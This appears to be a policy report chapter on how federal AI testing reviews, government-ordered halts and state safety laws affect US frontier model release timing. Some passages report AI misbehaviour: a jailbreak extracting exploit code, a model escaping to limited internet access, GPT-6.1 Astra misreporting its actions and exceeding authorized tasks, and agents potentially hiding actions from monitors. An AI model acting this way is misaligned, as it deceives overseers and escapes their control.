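The formula also assumes that fixes begin only after the review ends, which can overstate the delay. BrainAI Pro reports that OpenAI and outside evaluators identified and fixed vulnerabilities in the company's agents in real time. But a fix may need another round of tests, and the people making it may be the ones who were supposed to do the launch work. In that case, some of the work in *W* isn't parallel.

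#### Trusted partners and in-house use

The government's 30-day access period may not be the whole wait. Levi and colleagues read the June order as envisaging a release to "trusted partners" after that period and before any broad release. If the partner stage lasted two weeks, as the restricted stage did for GPT-5.6, and 21 days of work ran in parallel, the net delay would be 23 days for the general public (30 + 14 − 21) and 9 days for the partners (30 − 21). The 23-day figure is the relevant one for ordinary customers, but the 9-day figure may be closer to what matters for defending critical infrastructure.

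A more serious complication is that the review may limit how the developer's own staff use the model. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, describes leaked terms of the federal framework that would keep the model in a secure environment for the review and restrict company employees' use of it for 30 days. It is unclear from this description whether employees would lose access entirely or could still use the model for some purposes.

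If they lost it entirely, the rule would slow development as well as release, and the formula would understate the harm. By Google's own account, reported by Digital Trends, Argon increased code submissions by its in-house AI agents by more than 35% and cut the share of changes that had to be undone by nearly a third. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, but a month without such a tool could plausibly delay the next model a little. The American lead over China in internal models would then shrink, as well as the lead in public ones. The framework is voluntary, so a developer could avoid this by declining the review, but Levi and colleagues think that declining may put a company at a disadvantage in getting government contracts.

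### Reviewers and queues

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer is free as soon as the model arrives. One may not be, because Neil Chilson observed that developers had released six models in three months. Six 30-day reviews take 180 days of a team's time, and one team has only 90 days in three months. At that rate, the government needs at least two teams to avoid a queue.

Suppose one team takes 30 days to review each model, and a new model arrives every 15 days. The first model's review starts immediately, the second model waits 15 days and the third waits 30. The sixth waits 75 days. After its review, and allowing for the usual 21 days of parallel work, its release is 84 days late. Most of that delay is time spent waiting for the team. To account for this, a waiting time *Q* can be added to the formula, so that the sum inside the brackets is *Q* + *R* + *F* − *W*.

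Two teams could handle the same six models without a queue, but only if the models arrived at even intervals. Both teams would be fully booked, so they would have no time to catch up after a busy week. If three companies submitted models on the same day, one of them would wait a month. Frontier developers tend to watch each other's launches, so clustered submissions seem likely. If each review took 90 days, the government would need six teams.

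The delays could be shorter than in these cases, because reviewers might finish in ten days instead of the maximum 30, and some of the six models may not be powerful enough to need a review. But they could also be longer than the number of teams suggests. A model might need a cyber specialist, a biologist and someone with the right clearance, and a shortage of any one of them would slow the reviews.

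#### CAISI's capacity

CAISI's record gives a rough idea of how many evaluations it can handle. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. If CAISI did its 40 evaluations between then and May 2026, it averaged about two a month, the same rate as Chilson's six releases in three months.

The center's total of 40 evaluations is somewhat reassuring about how many it can do, but not about whether it can do thorough reviews against a deadline. Some of the evaluations covered models already on the market, so nobody was waiting for the result. The total also doesn't show how long each evaluation took or how many different models were involved.

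The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* calls the center "tiny" but gives no headcount. If the center did 24 reviews a year and spent its entire $10 million allocation on them, it would have about $417,000 for each. That allocation is midway between the budgets of the two nonprofits in Scott Alexander's cost estimate, so the federal government's main unit for testing frontier models has roughly as much money as a private evaluator. Companies that expect to be reviewed benefit if the center can finish its reviews, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

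The center has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might speed up decisions if those problems were causing delays, but it might also take experienced people from a unit that has few.

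Organizations other than CAISI could also review models. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, but the agency's capacity for this work is unknown. Private evaluators could do some of the testing. But companies can limit those evaluators' access or skip their evaluations, as the Associated Press notes, so they can't simply replace a government team.

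Britain's better-funded AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release, but it may not be able to help American reviewers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American reviewers would lose the benefit of tests that an ally could run at the same time.

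#### What happens when time runs out

A shortage of reviewers delays releases only if developers have to wait for a review. De Mooy proposes that a model be allowed to go ahead by default once the maximum period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal authority to keep restricting it. Under such a rule, the sixth model in the queue would be released after 30 days even though nobody had reviewed it, and the added delay would be 9 days instead of 84.

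Understaffing then reduces safety. A company could truthfully report that its model had gone through the review period, and customers might assume that someone had tested it. So people who worry about slow releases and people who worry about weak tests both have reason to want more reviewers, though they disagree about what should happen if those reviewers aren't hired.

### Waiting times under the federal framework

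The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalized its voluntary testing framework. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner.

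No public figure shows how long any model has waited under it. Astra and Argon are the obvious models to check, since both came out after August, but the dates when the government received them are unavailable. If it received Argon on the day of the announcement, testing took at most 13 of the 30 days allowed, but this estimate depends heavily on that unconfirmed date.

De Mooy suggests that the government publish yearly statistics on how many models it reviews, how long the reviews take and what it decides. She argues that the technical findings should be secret, but not the existence or duration of a review. A count of days seems unlikely to help an attacker. These statistics would supply *R* and perhaps *Q*. They would not supply *W*, because only the developer knows when it would otherwise have released the model, and a developer that dislikes the review has a reason to name an early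 date.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a testing rule on release dates, and such a study would be difficult to do well. By May 2026 all the major American developers were taking part in voluntary government testing, so there is no similar group of companies outside the system to compare them with. Comparing releases before and after the June order would be unreliable because, in the same months, models were becoming better at hacking and companies were spending more time on their own safeguards. The slowest releases might also involve the longest government reviews simply because the most dangerous models need both more testing and more safeguards.

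Comparing the release times of closed models with those of open-weight models, which the leaked terms exempt from review, would give only weak evidence of how much review delays a release. The two groups' developers differ in too many other ways, and with only a handful of frontier releases each quarter, one unusual launch could change the result.

The delay a rule adds depends on what would happen without it, which may be an informal review rather than no government involvement. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that dropping the May draft would leave the government to get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. If officials would have asked a company to hold back a dangerous model anyway, a formal rule with a deadline adds less delay than the formula gives, and could even shorten the wait.

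### Short tests and rushed testers

The developer usually determines how long pre-release tests last, because it picks the release date and the tests end when that date arrives. A test that lasted five days may therefore have needed thirty. This makes short tests weak evidence for supporters of testing rules who want to argue that the rules would cause little delay.

This objection is largely right. The Financial Times report in particular is evidence of how much time testers were getting, so it doesn't show that they can work quickly. CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent also support the objection, since the center found new vulnerabilities in a product that was already on the market. Longer testing before release might have caught them, although some flaws only appear in real-world use.

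Adequate tests may also be getting longer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even in tasks as simple as booking a flight. Testers used to check whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that test after making a huge mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step it took. That is more work than checking the final answer, and frontier agents now take on tasks with far more steps than booking a flight.

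A rule requiring adequate tests would not necessarily add a long delay. Suppose, hypothetically, that thorough testing takes 60 days and that when the final version is ready, the developer still has 21 days of launch work that can run alongside testing. If all the testing has to wait for the final version, it delays the release by 39 days. If testers can do 40 days of it beforehand, on an early version without safeguards, the remaining 20 days fit within the launch work and testing adds no delay. Outside evaluators did examine early versions of Astra before its release, so at least some tests can be done this way.

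Testers can do only part of their work early, because developers keep training a model until shortly before release, and the changes can affect both its abilities and how readily it refuses requests. Testers would have to repeat some of their work on the final version, and it's hard to know in advance how much. A rule that accepted early results without repeat testing would be quick, but the approved model would sometimes differ from the one customers got.

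If testers are rushed, opponents of a rule can argue that proper testing would take longer than the current record suggests. But they would also be conceding that current tests are inadequate, which makes the extra time more valuable. A supporter who says a few days are enough has to explain why a rule is needed when companies already allow that much. Evaluators' accounts of what they wanted to test but didn't get to would help more than further figures on how many days they had.

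## Releases halted for other reasons

No federal statute required anyone to test a frontier model in 2026, but American developers still stopped or postponed several. The government made Anthropic restrict two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third, and OpenAI twice paused its own training. A testing rule might save American developers time against China if it prevented stops longer than the testing itself.

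### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number working on cyber safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic's own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

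Researchers at Amazon then found a way around them. With their prompts, the model found several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. About a day later, on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, including those living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

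CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Americans could lawfully have continued using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew them for everyone that evening. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other models.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier (an automated filter on requests and answers), which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

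On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

Fear of China was apparently part of the motive for the halt. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that officials suspected entities in China could use advanced American models to attack American infrastructure. If Anthropic's tests are right, those attackers could get nothing from Amazon's technique that they couldn't get from Kimi. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government had not published its own evidence.

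### Export controls on a hosted model

The order's legal basis is also disputed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source of authority. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security.

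Fable 5 is a hosted model, so users send text to a server and get text back without receiving the software. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites, the software stays in the United States as long as the servers are there, whatever the user's nationality. The government can cite the rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. But it isn't clear that reading a model's answers counts as receiving the model.

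Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded any statutory authority the government could cite. Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended the license requirement for exports "including deemed export", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That wording suggests the department still believed the rule applied. In late July, Rasser called the question unsettled.

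If the courts decide that export law doesn't cover hosted models, the government couldn't use it to repeat the Fable order. Developers would then have less need for a new process to protect them from sudden stops, but officials would need one more in a real emergency.

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for two weeks from 26 June at the Trump administration's request, not under an order. The concerns behind the restriction came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Kundu also reports that the administration was to approve customers case by case. Sam Altman accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits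 Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

### Stops that companies chose

OpenAI's first training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 July the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which cites the break-in, early evidence of Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in the company's research as reasons for slowing down. Astra had no part in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because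 of cyber concerns.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. But OpenAI gave no start date, and the run may not have been due to begin that early.

Some of the lost computing time went to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply after the July shutdown. On 7 August the company put further restrictions on Astra, and in the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of that drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI may have lost more than 2% of its progress, however, since the restricted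 work may have been the most valuable. The new monitoring also continues to use computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the amount used by the activity it monitors.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* indicates that the pause also covered in-house use of the models.

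During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on those points. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, describes the release as canceled, so the model may never be released.

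Anthropic and Meta made similar decisions. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models in July, reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

| Cause | Case | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
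| Government order | Fable 5 | Public access | 19 days |
| Government request | GPT-5.6 | Wider release | About two weeks |
| Incident | OpenAI's first pause | Training of models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Incident and signs of dangerous capability | OpenAI's largest planned run | One training run | Up to 39 days |
| Incident | OpenAI's September pause | Training and in-house use of its most capable models | 11 days |
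| Probably incidents | Anthropic's August halt | External cyber evaluations, riskier training | Several weeks |
| Company's own standard | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Indefinite |
| Company's own standard | Muse | Release | — |

Most of the stops with a known length were shorter than a 30-day review window. But OpenAI's two pauses interrupted about 25 days of its most advanced training, so unlike an ordinary release delay, they could have narrowed the internal gap. Even the Fable order affected work inside Anthropic, because it barred the company's foreign employees from using the model.

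### Rasser's case for a review agency

Martijn Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with new legal powers for emergencies, safeguards against capture, adequate funding and a path toward mutual recognition with allies. He argues that the government now has only blunt tools for responding to security concerns, such as emergency export controls and private pressure, and lacks a trusted process for checking those concerns and proportionate remedies for them. In the Fable case, such an agency might have left the model available while Anthropic trained the new classifier.

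Rasser expects the objection that industry, or whoever holds power, would capture the agency. He replies that this already happened in June, when one company's unvalidated claims determined what happened to another company's product. Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a senior official there had publicly called its chief executive a liar. Rasser notes that some people would call the June order retaliation, but he doesn't rely on that. He thinks that even if the government's technical case was sound, it should have gone through an orderly process that applies to every developer.

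His reply is persuasive about the faults of the existing arrangement but less so about the agency, because a president who wanted to punish a company could try to do it through the agency's leadership. The safeguards against capture would have to prevent that.

### Whether a settled process would save time

Rasser's argument is mainly about fairness and predictability, but it also suggests that an orderly review could save time by preventing longer stops. A review that adds *d* days to each release and has a chance *p* of preventing a stop of *L* days saves time on average if *pL* is greater than *d*. In the earlier example with 21 days of parallel work, a 30-day review added 9 days, so it would have to prevent a stop as long as Fable's, which lasted 19 days, in about 47% of releases. One such withdrawal in a year of frequent releases is far below that rate. A review that added the full 30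 days would lose time even if it prevented a 19-day stop in every release.

The result is very different if the review runs alongside other work. If the government had begun a 30-day review of Fable on 10 May, it could have finished without delaying the 9 June launch. A review that also settled the dispute over Amazon's technique would have given the public 19 more days with the model. The GPT-5.6 delay is probably the best support for this argument, because OpenAI accepted it while the government was still working out the procedures for the June executive order. With those procedures in place, some or all of the two weeks might have overlapped with OpenAI's own preparations.

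It is much less clear that more testing would have helped Fable. The government had already taken part in thousands of hours of testing, but it and Anthropic lacked an agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was and what to do about it. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had been able to settle the matter on 12 June, the halt might have lasted a few days or never started, but that would not have required a fixed waiting period before release.

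Unless Congress limited the government's other powers, a company could wait 30 days for a review and still have its model blocked by an export order. A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to lawmakers in October is meant to prevent this. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but no other agency could suspend it. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The Amazon finding, if Anthropic described it accurately, would almost certainly not have met this standard. Such a limit could save developers a lot of time, but it would make it harder for officials to act quickly on a danger they had underestimated.

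A release review would mostly have come too late to catch the problems behind OpenAI's training pauses, because the break-in and the September incident happened during research and testing. Fixing them meant securing the company's own systems. Outside reviewers can find such weaknesses: in a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. It is unknown whether a similar review would have caught the weaknesses behind either pause. OpenAI itself spent weeks tightening its security in the summer and still had the September incident.

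OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited in-house use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to that model too. OpenAI's tests did catch the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. A government reviewer might have found the same fault, but the review would have saved no time because the model would still have been unfit for release. It might also have taken a team of reviewers a month, for a model that customers never got.

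A sudden stop does harm that a count of lost days leaves out. Customers can plan around a known wait before launch, but they may already rely on a model that is withdrawn on a Friday evening. MacCarthy argues that the Fable order showed foreign governments that American models have a kill switch, which will make it hard to persuade them to give up Chinese ones. A predictable review could therefore help American developers compete with China even if it saved no time, provided the government stopped withdrawing models without warning.

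## State disclosure and audit laws and their cost

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier model developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. None of them makes developers wait for a government to approve a model. If the laws slow American developers at all, they do so through paperwork, audits and the fear of fines.

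### Who has to comply

SB 53 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model must meet a few light requirements. Heavier ones apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

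The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies these definitions almost word for word. Illinois follows both states closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The California and New York definitions don't exempt foreign companies. A Chinese developer that crossed both thresholds and offered its model in New York would have the same legal duties as OpenAI. But collecting a fine would be much harder if the company had no American office and offered its model as a free download.

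### What the laws require and when

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

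Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have to report little more than the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card like the one OpenAI published with Astra can serve as the report.

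The required report delays a release only if it is the last thing to be ready. If a company finishes its tests two days before launch and needs five days to write them up, the launch slips by three days, unless the company would have waited for its system card anyway. Developers can give a model to outside evaluators before the report is ready, because the statutes don't count this as deployment. A limited launch to customers seems to count, so a company that launches in stages would need the report by the first stage.

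The framework could cause a less obvious delay, because a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. If a company has promised two weeks of outside testing before each release, it risks a fine by skipping the tests to beat a rival. It can legally drop that promise by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

| Duty of large developers | California | New York | Illinois | Can it postpone a release? |
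|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through the developer's own promises |
| Report on each new model | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before release | Only if the report is late |
| Send the state summaries of risks from in-house use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Regularly | No |
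| Report critical incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | No |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Not directly |

The Illinois entries draw on LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

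California and New York define a critical incident narrowly. A break-in by AI agents that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. Both states give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

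Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step from transparency to verification. The auditor checks once a year whether the company has complied with the law, so a launch doesn't have to wait for the next audit. The audit could still take time from staff who would otherwise be preparing a launch.

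New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles licensing, but the statute doesn't provide for any review of the model. The statement mostly covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and it lasts two years unless something important changes. The penalty for not filing is up to $1,000 a day, so a company that launched a model and filed 30 days late could owe up to $30,000 under this provision, plus any unpaid fees.

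California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the main duties. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### How the laws became milder

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model and to be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce that ban.

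Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not mention China, but he discussed competition more broadly, noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warning against curtailing innovation. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

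SB 53 does little to meet those objections. It still selects models by computing power, and it puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. But it is less burdensome than SB 1047. It has no ban on dangerous releases, no shutdown requirement, no state board to oversee developers and no duties for companies that rent out computing power. Its penalties are also lower. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused serious harm could have owed 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. The lighter burden probably mattered more to SB 53's success than the choice of models, though Newsom did not put it that way.

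Lawmakers weakened SB 53 further before passing it, according to the Assembly committee, to address opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let companies send their assessments of in-house risks to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

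Both supporters and opponents of SB 53 made arguments about competition. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, and objected to rules that singled out large developers. Anthropic supported the bill because it would create "a level playing field". The company wrote that without a legal duty, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. This is a good argument about competition among American companies but a weaker one about competition with China, because California can do little if a Chinese developer skips safety work or disclosure at home.

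California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. His office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as supporting both innovation and public safety. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

New York's law changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The technology industry lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she agreed to sign the original in December 2025 in return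 for lawmakers' promise to make her changes the next year. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amended RAISE Act dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* lists the earlier maximums as $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. The amendment also limited the heavier duties to companies with high revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But it kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added California's requirement for a report on each new model.

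Both states therefore dropped the provision most likely to stop a release. An opponent of testing rules could argue that this shows how burdensome the original bills were, but it may only show how effective the lobbying was. Neither ban took effect, so nobody could measure its burden.

### What compliance costs

California's official estimates cover the state's own costs. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The department based these figures on needing eight staff, including lawyers and analysts, plus outside consultants. The analysis doesn't estimate what developers would spend.

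New York makes large developers pay the cost of running its law. If the state's new office costs $2 million a year and the five main American developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000. That would be 0.08% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the lowest level at which the duty to pay applies, and a smaller share for companies with more revenue.

The fee is probably a small part of the cost. Scott Alexander's figure of $25 million a year for a large company's testing is the nearest thing to an independent estimate, and would be 5% of the same $500 million. But it is a poor measure of the cost these laws add, because they don't prescribe particular tests and the leading companies were already running their own. Anthropic told California lawmakers that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic had an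 interest in saying so, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had published similar safety policies.

The cost could be higher for a company that has disclosed less. The New York and California legislatures both found that the information some developers disclosed was not consistent or sufficient. The laws require new work from those developers, as intended.

Neither estimate counts the time of senior researchers, who are scarce and may be the only people able to explain a model's test results. If ten of them spent two weeks on the report for each of six releases a year, that would take 120 weeks of work, or about two and a half people working full-time. At $1 million a year each, their time would cost $2.5 million, or 0.5% of $500 million. The lost research might matter far more to the company than the salaries. But the law adds only the hours beyond what the company would have spent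 on a voluntary system card.

Legal caution is another omitted cost. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The trade groups complained that California could fine a company $1 million for a possible paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. A company that worries about this may have its lawyers check every line of a system card just before launch. That could delay each release by a few days, though nobody seems to have measured it. The cost of the Illinois audits is also unknown, since the first ones aren't due until 2028.

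### Three state laws or one national law

Developers often say that differing state laws burden them more than one national rule would. Even Anthropic, when it endorsed SB 53, said it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) also call the state laws an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The California, New York and Illinois laws have much in common. Davis Wright Tremaine counts Illinois as the third state to use the same core template, and Morrison Foerster thinks New York's amendment may make it easier to comply in several states. A company can write one framework and one report per model and publish them for everyone. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from adding their own rules.

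Where the laws differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest. Suppose a company discovers a critical incident at noon on 1 March 2027. It has until noon on 4 March to report to New York and Illinois, and until 16 March to report to California. If it sends all three states the same report on 4 March, the extra work is mostly filling in different forms, but it loses the 12 extra days California allows to find out what happened.

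If an Illinois law makes every large developer hire an auditor, Illinois has in effect set a national rule that people in the other 49 states had no vote on. State laws could also diverge. New York's new office can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements, while California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions in that state's law every year. Complying with slightly different definitions in twenty states would be much more burdensome than complying with nearly identical ones in three.

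A national law would remove the duplication, but it wouldn't necessarily be less burdensome. A federal law with a 30-day review window could delay releases more than all three state laws combined. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own.

In December 2025 the White House tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. Neither repeals a statute, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards. Illinois followed in July 2026. Developers have to prepare for these laws until a court or Congress overrides them, so the order may have added legal uncertainty without reducing developers' work. Congress could resolve that uncertainty, but a reworked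 version of the FRONTIER Act would override only less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What rivals could learn from safety reports

Opponents of SB 53 also argued that disclosure gives away secrets. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told lawmakers that the reports could reveal business strategies and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. If Chinese developers learned something useful from the reports, the laws would shrink the American lead without delaying any release.

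The required contents of a report are unlikely to help a rival much, because they don't include the model's design, training methods or weights. Developers may also redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, which might interest a competitor more.

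Astra's system card shows what a rival might learn from a detailed report. Readers can tell from its refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks that about one in twelve got through, but not which prompts to use. The results on hacking and biology show what a frontier model can do, which may help a competitor decide where to invest. Once a model is on sale, though, anyone with access can run many of the same tests, so the report is most informative about abilities that the company withholds from ordinary customers, such as Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions. OpenAI published most of this detail voluntarily, since the statutes require only summaries.

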